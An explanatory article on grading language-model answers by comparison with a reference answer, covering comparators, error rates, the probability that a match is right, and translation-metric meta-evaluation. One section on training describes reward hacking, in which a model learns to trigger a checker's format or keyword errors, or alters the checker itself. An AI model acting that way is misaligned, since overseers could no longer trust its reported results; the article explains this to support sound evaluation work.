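# Checking a model's answer against the overseer's own answer, and when that fails as verification

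## What checking by comparison is

Checking by comparison means grading an answer by comparing it with another answer to the same question. Teachers do this when they mark a test against an answer key, and so do many systems that grade and train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *overseer* is the person or model responsible for the check. The *candidate answer* is the answer being checked, and the *reference answer* is the standard it is compared with. The overseer accepts the candidate if the two answers agree and rejects it if they differ.

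### The procedure

In its full form, the method has three steps. First, the overseer answers the question without seeing the candidate answer. Then a *comparator*, which is whatever decides whether two answers count as the same, compares them. Finally, the overseer treats a match as proof that the candidate is correct. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school problem in which Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie. The overseer gets 17 and the candidate answer is 11, so the candidate fails.

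The overseer answers without seeing the model's answer because a wrong answer can mislead it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used language models as *judges*, meaning models that grade other models' answers, with or without a reference answer. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could misjudge elementary mathematics problems that it was able to solve on its own, because the wrong solutions it was grading misled it. Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading, within the same prompt, helped only partly, because the judge often repeated the candidate's mistake in its own working. So they had the judge answer in a separate run and then pasted that answer into the grading prompt as the reference. Lin and colleagues kept this design, but their prompt also tells the judge to solve the question once more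 and compare the new result with both answers, so the judge doesn't rely on the reference alone.

People can follow the same routine. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used it to build SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One human annotator wrote a question and its answer, and another answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team then prompted a ChatGPT model to compare the two answers and dropped the question if the model found that they disagreed. Here a match is evidence for the reference answer itself, which is then used to grade every model that takes the test.

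In everyday use, the overseer often takes the reference from an answer key of this sort instead of answering the question. The key is still independent of the candidate, but its quality depends on whoever wrote it.

### Where it is used and why it appeals

Checking by comparison is most familiar from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It is also used in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a training method in which an automatic check of each answer determines the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Usually, the model writes several responses to a question, and the checker compares each one with the reference answer, or runs it against tests if it is a program, then gives it a reward of 1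 or 0. Both testing and training also use judges that have a reference answer in their prompt.

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the score from a reward model without a reference as *R*(*q*, *r*), where *q* is the question and *r* is the response. With a reference, the score becomes *R*(*q*, *gt*, *r*), where *gt* ("ground truth") is the answer that the designers treat as correct.

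Gupta and Joshi explain that comparison is appealing for training because the reward takes little compute, it needs no human annotation, and developers have widely assumed that models would find it hard to game. Comparison also doesn't require an overseer to inspect the model's reasoning, so someone who cannot follow a long derivation can still compare its last line with a result obtained in some other way.

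Checking by comparison also passes a candidate solution that reaches the right answer through invalid steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the designer meant to reward sound reasoning, the check has failed even though the comparison was accurate.

### Four kinds of comparator

**Exact and symbolic rules.** The simplest comparator tests whether two strings of characters are identical. OpenAI's *Graders*, the developer documentation for a set of grading tools that the company is phasing out, also describes a looser rule that passes any output containing the reference. If the reference is "Paris", this rule accepts a full sentence that gives Paris as the answer, but it also accepts "certainly not Paris". Mathematical checkers extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and test for equivalence, so they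 can count "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) observe in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π may depend on the question and the scoring criterion. The two should match if an exercise asks for an approximate value, but not if it asks for an exact one.

**Word-overlap metrics.** A *similarity metric* is a formula or trained model that scores how close a candidate text is to a reference text. The older ones count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the two texts share. A single word is a 1-gram, and a pair of neighbouring words is a 2-gram. BLEU, which was developed for machine translation, measures the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a metric of the same name for grading summaries, which measures the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

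**Metrics based on learned representations.** Here a neural network first turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content tend to receive vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **u** and **v**:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors representing two texts point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's tools offer this score for testing models but not for training them. To turn the score into a verdict, somebody has to choose the threshold above which two texts count as matching, because the formula doesn't provide one.

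A *matcher* is a language model whose only task is to decide whether the candidate answer means the same as the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether the two are equivalent in meaning or function in the context of the question. The context matters because short answers can rarely be understood without the question.

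A matcher's instructions have to specify how to grade answers that differ from the reference. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference is Wout Weghorst. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, a sentence naming Weghorst and the minutes of his goals is correct, an answer naming both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the test, keeps this scheme. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a shorter prompt, under which an answer is correct if it "gives the same information as the gold target" and adds nothing contradictory. An answer that gives only part of the reference, without contradicting it, is "not attempted" under the original definitions but "incorrect" under the *Cortex*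 prompt.

Some judges with a reference apply a looser test than a matcher does. The prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has the judge pick which of two candidates "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference", so one wins even if both are wrong. A sample prompt in OpenAI's documentation awards 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise, with the pass threshold also set at 0.5.

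### A worked example

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take the drug". It has seven words and six pairs of neighbouring words: *the patient*, *patient should*, *should not*, *not take*, *take the*, *the drug*. If a candidate answer is "The patient should take the drug", all six of its words and four of its five pairs (all but *should take*) occur in the reference. Another candidate, "He must avoid this medicine", shares no words with the reference.

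| Candidate answer | Share of its own words and pairs found in the reference (BLEU's direction) | Share of the reference's words and pairs recovered (ROUGE's direction) | Same advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take the drug | 6 of 6 words, 4 of 5 pairs | 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 pairs | No, the opposite |
| He must avoid this medicine | 0 of 5 words, 0 of 4 pairs | 0 of 7 words, 0 of 6 pairs | Yes |

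Counting in either direction gives the dangerous answer a much higher score than the right one. The full BLEU formula also counts runs of three and four words and lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. The candidate that drops "not" shares no four-word run with the reference, so on this one sentence the unadjusted formula gives both candidates zero, which removes the wrong ranking but doesn't distinguish the two answers.

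Chin-Yew Lin knew that overlap could miss a change of meaning. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only one word pair, *the gunman*, with the reference "police killed the gunman", so they receive the same 2-gram score. His remedy, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It scores the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5, which ranks them correctly. But removing "not" keeps the other words in order, so "The patient should take the drug" still matches six of the seven words in the reference, "The patient should not take the drug".

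Among the other comparators, an exact-match rule rejects both candidates, including the correct one. The result for a learned representation can't be calculated by hand, because it depends on whether training has pushed a sentence and its negation apart. A matcher is correctly instructed to compare meaning rather than wording, but its verdict is only as reliable as its reading of the sentences. Microsoft's documentation recommends text-similarity metrics for matching paraphrases where an exact match would be too strict, and its sample configuration uses BLEU with a pass threshold of 0.8. The paraphrase "He must avoid this medicine" would fall below that threshold.

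### Matching and direct checks

A *direct check* tests whether an answer has the required property, without comparing it with another answer. Examples include running a program to see whether it sorts a list and checking a formal proof with proof-checking software. A judge without a reference answer also attempts a direct check, since its task is to decide whether the response is correct.

Whether it is easier to match an answer against a reference or to check it directly depends on the task, as Chandak and colleagues explain. Simple software can reliably compare a mathematical expression with a known numerical answer, whereas deciding from the question alone whether the expression is right may mean solving the problem. The direct check is easier when the task is to draw a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop, because it only has to follow the lines and look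 for a loop. Matching requires working out whether two graphs have the same structure under different labels, which is a much harder computation. Matching can also reject correct answers. A triangle and a square both contain a loop, so if the reference is a triangle, a comparator that works perfectly will reject a correct square.

### Wrong verdicts and how to count them

A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the check passes, and a *false rejection* is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Researchers often call them false positives and false negatives. In the drug example, "The patient should take the drug" would be a false acceptance if the check passed it, and "He must avoid this medicine" would be a false rejection if the check marked it wrong.

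Gupta and Joshi define the false acceptance rate as the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct answers that fail. If a check passes 72 of 80 correct answers and 5 of 20 wrong ones, its false rejection rate is 10% (8 of 80) and its false acceptance rate is 25% (5 of 20). But only 5 of the 77 answers it accepts are wrong, about 6.5%. An overseer deciding whether to trust an accepted answer needs this last figure, which changes with the quality of the model under test even when the check stays the same.

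Estimating such rates requires knowing which answers are correct. *Meta-evaluation* is the study of how well an evaluation method agrees with a more trusted one, usually expert human ratings. Yan and colleagues collected questions, reference answers and model responses, and had at least two people label each response as correct or incorrect. They defined a grader's accuracy as the share of responses on which its verdict matches the human label. When a metric returns a score rather than a verdict, researchers compute a correlation, as Lin did between ROUGE scores and human scores for the same summarising systems.

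The human ratings in such studies sometimes depend on the reference too. Chandak and colleagues' annotators graded responses to specialist questions by comparing them with the reference answer, because the subjects were too technical for them to grade any other way. The human scores that Lin used came from judges who measured how much of one human-written summary each candidate covered. Studies built this way test how well the machine compares a response with the reference. If the reference is wrong, the human and the machine will agree on the wrong verdict, and their agreement will look like success.

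### Where error can enter

The reference can be wrong or incomplete. When the overseer writes it, any mistakes in it become part of the standard, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may then penalise a correct response for not matching its own wrong answer. If the candidate contains the same mistake, the two answers match and the check passes them. How often this can happen depends on the *shared error rate*, which is how often two answerers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. An incomplete reference can make the check reject correct answers. SimpleQA gives the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, which could be correctly answered with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. It therefore required question writers to specify "which city" or "which company".

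The comparator can misjudge whether two answers match even when the reference is correct, as word overlap does with the drug advice. Errors can also arise before the comparison, when software extracts the wrong text from a long response as the final answer.

Training adds a danger that a one-off test doesn't have, because a model rewarded for whatever the comparator accepts can learn to produce answers that pass without being right. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Gupta and Joshi distinguish a checker's random errors from errors that depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword, because a model can learn to trigger only the second kind. They also list a more drastic route, in which a model with enough access alters the checker or its surroundings. OpenAI's documentation suggests having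 human experts grade the model as well, because a model that has hacked its grader will score highly with the grader and poorly with the experts.

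## What a match or mismatch can show in theory

A question can have more than one correct answer, but comparison tests only whether a response is equivalent to one particular correct answer. Chandak and colleagues write *A* for the set of correct answers and *R* for the model's response. Grading the response means deciding whether *R* ∈ *A* (*R* is a member of *A*). A matcher decides whether *R* ≡ *a* (*R* is equivalent to *a*), where *a* is the reference answer. When the two tests give different results, the verdict is wrong even if the reference is correct and the matcher judges equivalence correctly.

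### One correct answer or many

When a question has only one correct answer, testing whether a model's answer is equivalent to it amounts to testing whether the model is correct. If that answer is 17, for example, a good comparator accepts "17", "seventeen" and "34/2". Chandak and colleagues point out that anyone who can always answer such a question can also check other answers, by solving the problem once and comparing. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who can only recognise the correct answer might have to test a huge number of candidates before finding it. This argument is the best theoretical support for checking by comparison, but it requires an overseer that is never wrong and a question with a single correct answer.

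The prompt "Name a prime number below 30" has ten correct answers: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. Suppose the overseer and the model each pick one of the ten at random. The model has a one in ten chance of picking the same number as the overseer, so a check that accepts only matching answers rejects 90% of the model's answers, even though all of them are correct.

People and models rarely choose each correct answer equally often, and a popular answer makes matches more common. Let *s* be the chance that two correct answers match. If the overseer and the model have the same preferences but choose independently, *s* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct answers. For ten equally likely answers, *s* = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If both say 7 70% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine primes, *s* rises to about 0.5. The rejected answers are then mainly unusual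 ones. A model that says 7 fails three times in ten, and one that says 23 fails 29 times in 30.

Adding references reduces false rejections slowly. When ten correct answers are equally likely, a list of nine still rejects a tenth of correct responses. An overseer that builds the list by answering the question repeatedly will also repeat some answers. After *n* random picks it has covered 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the correct answers on average, which is 65% after ten picks and 88% after twenty, and passing 95% takes 29 picks. If every pick has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten picks are all correct is only about 60%, and the check will accept any wrong answer on the list if the model gives it. A longer list therefore reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. For some questions, no list could be complete. One of Chandak and colleagues' examples is a request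 for an odd number, which anyone can check by dividing by two.

The alternative is to ask only questions that have one correct answer, as Chandak and colleagues did. They started with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and used a language model to select about 5,500 that seemed answerable without the options. They sampled 800 of these, and both human annotators judged that 493 were specific enough and had a unique answer. The selection removed many questions in law, psychology and history. The team says its favourable results for matching don't apply to questions with several correct answers, and considers matching a poor fit for translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding.

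Showing the model a list of options also leaves only one acceptable answer, but it changes the task from producing an answer to choosing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose among the options without seeing the questions, to test how much the options alone reveal about the answer. The model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score 10%.

### A task where a direct check is easier

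Besides the request for a graph with a closed loop, Chandak and colleagues consider a request for one in which the shortest path between two named points has a given length, say 3 between A and B. To check the graph directly, a computer starts at A, marks every point one line away, then every point two lines away, and continues until it reaches B. The graph is correct if B first appears at the third step. This is quick even for a large graph, because the computer only has to follow each line a few times.

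Matching needs a list of reference answers. The smallest correct graph is a chain, A–X–Y–B. A fifth point can connect to any selection of these four points that doesn't include both A and B, since connecting it to both would create a path of length 2. Of the 16 possible selections, 12 meet this condition, and each produces a graph with a different structure. The question sets no limit on the number of points, so the list of correct graphs is infinite.

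Comparing the response with even one reference can also be difficult, since it means deciding whether two graphs have the same structure (the *graph isomorphism problem*). Chandak and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, but researchers have not established that. Xiao, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Isomorphism*, report that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem or proved it NP-complete. *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) traces this open question back to 1972. László Babai's *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial, and concludes that the problem is not NP-complete unless equally fast algorithms exist for every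 problem in NP.

The correction doesn't affect the example's main point. Even if a computer could compare two graphs instantly, the overseer would still need an endless list of references, while the direct check needs none.

Checking an answer directly can also be hard. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for two graphs that have different structures. Producing such a pair is easy, since any two graphs with different numbers of lines will do, but checking an arbitrary pair means solving the graph isomorphism problem. Comparing the pair with the overseer's own doesn't help either, because there are infinitely many correct pairs.

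### How likely a matching answer is to be right

So far we have assumed that the overseer is always right. To allow for mistakes, let *p* be the overseer's accuracy and *q* the model's, where accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. As before, *s* is the chance that two correct answers match. The shared error rate, *c*, is the chance that the two answers match when both are wrong.

Two assumptions keep the calculation simple. The comparator never makes a mistake, and whether the overseer is right on a question is independent of whether the model is right on it. Every question then falls into one of four cases:

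| Overseer | Model | How often this happens | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *pq* | *s* |
| Right | Wrong | *p*(1 − *q*) | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *p*)*q* | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | *c* |

Matches come only from the top and bottom rows. The probability that the model is right, given a match, is the top row's share of them:

P(right | match) = *pqs* / (*pqs* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*)

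For a question type with a single correct answer, *s* = 1. If *c* = 0.6 and the overseer and the model are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.024), or about 0.96, so a match raises confidence in the model's answer from 80% to about 96%. With the same *c*, if each is right only 30% of the time, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.294), or about 0.23. A match is then evidence against the model's answer, because it lowers confidence from 30% to about 23%.

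This happens because the weak overseer matches wrong answers more often than correct ones. A correct answer from the model produces a match with probability *ps*, since the overseer has to be right and also give the same correct answer. A wrong answer produces a match with probability (1 − *p*)*c*. A match therefore counts in the model's favour only if

*ps* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.6, the overseer's accuracy must exceed 37.5% for a match to raise the probability that the model's answer is right. The model's own accuracy affects how high that probability is after a match, but not whether the match raises or lowers it.

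Having many correct answers makes the condition harder to meet. If *s* falls to 0.1, as with the ten primes, and *c* stays at 0.6, the overseer has to be right more than 86% of the time. If the overseer and the model are each right 80% of the time, a match *lowers* the chance that the model is right from 80% to 73%. This combination of *s* and *c* requires a question with many correct answers and one tempting wrong one. In the prime example, people who forget that 1 isn't a prime might all give 1, while those who know the rule spread their answers over the ten primes.

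On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so *c* = 1, and a match is useful only if the overseer is right more than half the time. If two wrong answers never match, *c* = 0, and every matching answer is correct, however weak the overseer is. The value of *c* therefore matters as much as the overseer's accuracy, and it has to be measured for the answerers and questions concerned.

### What a mismatch shows

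The same four cases give the probability that the model is right when the answers differ. A correct answer fails to match with probability 1 − *ps*, so

P(right | mismatch) = *q*(1 − *ps*) / (1 − *pqs* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*)

The most important case for oversight is a model that is more accurate than its overseer. Suppose *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.95, *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.6, and there are 1,000 questions. The model and overseer are both right on 665 and give the same wrong answer on 9. Their answers differ on the other 326. Only the model is right on 285 of those, or about 87%, only the overseer is right on 35, and both are wrong on 6.

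An overseer that treated each mismatch as an error by the model would reject 285 of the model's 950 correct answers and catch 41 of its 50 wrong ones. The false rejection rate is 30%, which is how often the overseer is wrong, and the false acceptance rate is 18%, because the check misses the other 9 wrong answers. A developer who trained the model to remove the mismatches would mostly be training it to copy the overseer's mistakes.

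Mismatches still help an overseer decide which answers to check. The model is wrong on 5% of all questions, about 13% of the mismatches and 1.3% of the 674 matches. An overseer with time for only a few direct checks can therefore expect to find more errors by checking mismatches than by checking questions at random.

The results for several combinations show how much the meaning of each outcome can vary:

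| Overseer's accuracy *p* | Model's accuracy *q* | *s* | *c* | Model right, given a match | Model right, given a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 96% | 48% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 73% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 23% | 34% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.1 | 65% | 24% |
| 70% | 95% | 1 | 0.6 | 99% | 87% |

When the model and the overseer are equally accurate, a mismatch gives no reason to trust one over the other. In the top row, only the model is right on 16% of questions, only the overseer is right on another 16%, and both are wrong with different answers on 1.6%. The overseer learns that at least one answer is wrong, but has to find out which by other means.

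### When both find the same questions hard

Neither assumption behind these figures is realistic. A comparator that sometimes passes answers that differ will accept some of the model's mistakes even when the overseer is right. If the model and the overseer are each right 80% of the time, with *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.6, a faultless comparator accepts 24 wrong answers in 1,000 questions. A comparator that wrongly passes 5% of differing pairs accepts about 33.

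The assumption of independence usually causes more trouble. Some questions are harder than others for almost everyone, so when the overseer gets one wrong, the model is more likely to have got it wrong as well. Imagine 800 easy questions on which each answerer is right 95% of the time and 200 hard ones on which each is right 20% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, and within each group their mistakes are still independent. Keeping *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.6 gives these results:

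| | 800 easy questions | 200 hard questions | All 1,000 | All 1,000, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 722 | 8 | 730 | 640 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 128 | 130 | 40 |
| Both wrong, and the answers match | about 1 | about 77 | 78 | 24 |
| Share of matches that are right | 99.8% | 9% | 90% | 96% |

Shared difficulty moves 90 questions into each of the top two rows of the table. The number of cases where both are right rises modestly, from 640 to 730, but the number where both are wrong more than triples, from 40 to 130. The number of wrong answers the check accepts also more than triples.

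Nearly all of those errors fall on the hard questions, where a match is right only 9% of the time, compared with 90% overall. An overseer that measured how reliable matches are on a mixed test and applied the result to its hardest cases would trust those matches far too much. It can avoid this by estimating accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, but that requires known answers to some of the hard questions.

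Dependence can also help the overseer. If two answerers are each right 80% of the time but never fail on the same question, every answer they agree on is correct. An overseer whose weaknesses differ from the model's can therefore be more useful than an equally accurate one with the same weaknesses.

### How concentrated the wrong answers are

The shared error rate, *c*, depends on how wrong answers spread over the possible mistakes. If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers and each answerer chooses among them independently, *c* is 0.1. If only one wrong answer is possible, *c* is 1. Khanbayov and Kurban use the same idea in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) to work out when agreement guarantees a correct answer.

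They study one model that answers the same question several times, not an overseer and a model. *Agreement* is the share of its answers that match its most common answer. They measure how widely the errors spread with *L*, the total probability of all wrong answers divided by the probability of the most common wrong answer. *L* is 1 if there is only one possible mistake, 2 if there are two equally common mistakes, and 3 if there are three.

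The wrong answers together can't make up more than 100% of the model's answers, so the most common wrong one can't make up more than 1/*L* of them. If agreement exceeds 1/*L*, the most common answer must therefore be correct. With *L* = 2, any answer the model gives more than half the time is correct, and with *L* = 3 the threshold falls to a third. With *L* = 1 the threshold is 100%, which agreement can't exceed, so even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

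Calculating *L* for a new question requires knowing its correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring *L* on questions with known answers and using the resulting threshold on new ones, which works only if errors are spread in a similar way across both sets. To measure *L*, they wrote a program that draws charts from data, so the data determines the correct answer to each question exactly. The program drew each chart in eight styles, varying features such as colours, fonts and plotting software but not the data. Three image-reading models each answered 1,050 questions, once for every style.

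The errors were highly concentrated. Among questions with non-numerical answers where the model's most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, corresponding to thresholds of 75% and 67%. For 27% to 31% of these questions, *L* was exactly 1, meaning all the model's wrong answers were the same.

However, a median is not a safe threshold. Half of the cases have an *L* at or below it, so an overseer that accepted everything above 75% agreement would still accept some wrong answers. No threshold works for every question, because some cases have *L* = 1. Consistent with this, even where agreement was highest, the models were right on only 86% to 92% of questions. Agreement was still a good guide to which answers deserved more trust. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, agreement was higher on the correct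 one about 86% to 91% of the time.

Agreement in a small sample also tends to look higher than it is. In one of Khanbayov and Kurban's examples, a model gives its most common answer 50% of the time and three others 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two answers from this model match 34% of the time. Measured agreement is 100% when they match and 50% when they don't, so it averages 67%, which is 17 percentage points too high. With eight answers, the excess falls to 4 points.

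Asking again removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model misreads a chart the same way in every style, more answers make its wrong conclusion look better supported. Khanbayov and Kurban's charts came from a single program, and their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks or newer models. The limit on repetition, however, follows from the mathematics.

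A software fault in their own study shows how easily repeated checks can lose their value. The choice between two plotting programs caused more disagreement than any other feature of style, but for a time the fault made one program draw every chart. Until the fault was fixed, agreement predicted correctness less well on all three models than a simpler signal, the average probability the model had assigned to the words of its answer. Afterward, agreement predicted correctness better than that signal on two models and about equally well on the third.

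## How closely comparison scores follow human judgement

The calculations above assume that the comparator makes few or no errors. Researchers use meta-evaluation to measure how accurate real comparators are, and machine translation has the longest record of it. Comparison is hard in translation because any passage has many good translations. It is easier for short answers to factual and mathematical questions, where comparison scores agree much more closely with human judgement.

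### How researchers measure agreement

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs one contest for translation systems and another for the automatic graders that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Participants entered 36 of them, and the other 24 were large language models and online translation services. For most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each passage and then rated it from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good".

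*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) then compared these ratings with the scores of 48 automatic graders. Some graders compared each translation with a reference that a professional translator had written from scratch, while others were given only the original passage and the translation.

Agreement can be measured at two levels. At *system level*, the scores are averaged over all the passages a system translated, and the question is whether the grader and the annotators prefer the same system. At *segment level*, the question is whether they prefer the same translation of a single passage. (A segment used to be one sentence, but in 2025 it was usually a paragraph.)

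The system-level measure in 2025 was *soft pairwise accuracy*, which also takes account of how clear the preference is. For each pair of systems, a statistical test turns the human ratings into a p-value, which is close to 0 if the first system is clearly better, close to 1 if the second is, and about 0.5 if there is nothing between them. The same test on the grader's scores gives a second p-value. The grader's mark for that pair is

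1 − |*p*(human) − *p*(grader)|

If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.01 and the grader's scores give 0.5, the mark is 0.51. If the grader's scores strongly favour the opposite ranking, with a p-value of 0.99, the mark falls to 0.02. The final figure is the average mark over all pairs of systems, and an uninformative grader gets about 0.5.

The segment-level measure checks whether the grader and the annotator agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or agree that they are equal. Automatic scores are rarely exactly equal, so the organisers choose a small gap for each grader and count two scores as a tie if they differ by less than that.

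### Why a good ranking can hide unreliable verdicts

Suppose annotators would rate system A 2 points above system B on every passage, and a metric estimates this gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 20 points. On one passage, the metric scores A higher only 54% of the time. Averaging over 400 passages divides the standard deviation by the square root of 400, leaving 1 point, and the metric then scores A higher about 98% of the time. So a metric that is excellent for choosing between systems can be almost useless for judging one translation. An overseer checking a particular answer needs a metric that is reliable on single answers, and high system-level agreement with annotators is little evidence of that.

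Averaging reduces only the errors that vary from passage to passage. Suppose the metric also takes 3 points off everything A writes, because A's style differs from the reference translator's. The measured gap is then centred on −1 point instead of +2. With 400 passages, the metric ranks A higher only 16% of the time, and adding more passages makes the wrong ranking more likely.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes correcting this bias with a small number of human ratings. In the simplest version, the metric scores a large set of passages, and both the metric and annotators score a smaller set. For example, the metric might put A ahead by 3 points on the large set. On the smaller set, it might put A ahead by 3.2 points where annotators put A ahead by 1.2. The metric is then overstating the gap by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 1 point.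 The full version weights the metric's scores to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The method also measures how useful a metric is in practice, by the share of human ratings it saves. When unrated passages far outnumber rated ones, that share is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score gaps and the annotators'. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and 0.3 saves about 9%. Even a poor metric therefore helps, as long as people rate some of the output. But the saving applies only to comparisons between systems, and correcting an average can't show which individual translations the metric got wrong.

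### BLEU and its critics

BLEU, a word-overlap metric, was the standard in translation research when Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn published *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* in 2006. They pointed out that the order of the matched phrases has little effect on a BLEU score. One can cut a translation between any two neighbouring words that don't occur together in the reference and rearrange the pieces without lowering the score, so a sensible translation and a huge number of scrambled ones can score the same. They also described a 2005 evaluation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score. They concluded that an improvement in BLEU is neither necessary nor sufficient for an improvement in translation.

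Researchers had kept using BLEU partly because its system-level correlation with human ratings looked high. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn showed that one or two very bad systems could produce much of that correlation. An invented example shows how:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 30 |
| B | 82 | 31 |
| C | 81 | 32 |
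| D | 80 | 33 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

The correlation across all five systems is 0.98, but without E it is −1. The metric ranks the four good systems in exactly the reverse of the correct order, so of the ten possible pairs of systems, it ranks only the four that include E correctly. Lavie and colleagues cite this weakness to explain why WMT now uses measures based on rankings.

The references were a further source of error. Markus Freitag, David Grangier and Isaac Caswell argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) that professional translators tend to follow the wording and structure of the original closely. Metrics that use such references favour systems that do the same over those that write more naturally. When linguists paraphrased the references, every metric the team tested agreed better with human ratings. Giving BLEU several ordinary references did not improve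 its agreement with human ratings of high-quality translations. In theory, adding references helps because each new one covers answers the others miss, but references from translators with the same habits don't do this.

### What the 2025 contest found

The WMT25 results differ sharply between the two levels. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Grader | What it sees besides the translation | System level | Segment level |
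|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model | Original | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model | Original and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref, the same model without a reference | Original | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4, a general-purpose language model | Original | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, learned word representations | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, overlap of character sequences | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
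| BLEU, overlap of word sequences | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand, a deliberately handicapped grader | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src, a deliberately handicapped grader | Original, but not the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models working without a reference were best at choosing between systems. Simple comparison with a reference was better on single passages, where the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which, like YiSi-1, is based on learned representations.

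Sentinel-src is not given the translation, so it scores every translation of a passage the same and always produces a tie. Its segment-level score of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the annotators rated as equal. A grader that ranked translations at random, without ties, would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 0.40 of the total. The best comparator reached 0.558, so it agreed with the annotators on little more than half of the pairs, and random ranking alone would achieve most of that agreement.

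Sentinel-cand is given neither the original nor a reference, so it can judge only whether the translation reads well. It scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1. Claude 4 scored 0.352, which is lower than random ordering would score, possibly because a language model asked for a score from 0 to 100 tends to choose from a few round numbers. If it gives 90 to two translations that the annotator rated 85 and 92, it gets no credit for that pair. Such ties would make the language models look worse at judging passages than they are.

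The result surprised Lavie and colleagues because trained metrics had beaten simple overlap in recent years. They note that the contest used fewer passages than before, that these were longer and harder, and that it covered more languages. Some translation systems had also been tuned to the trained metrics. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with an older measure hardly changed the system-level results, and the organisers do not settle on a cause.

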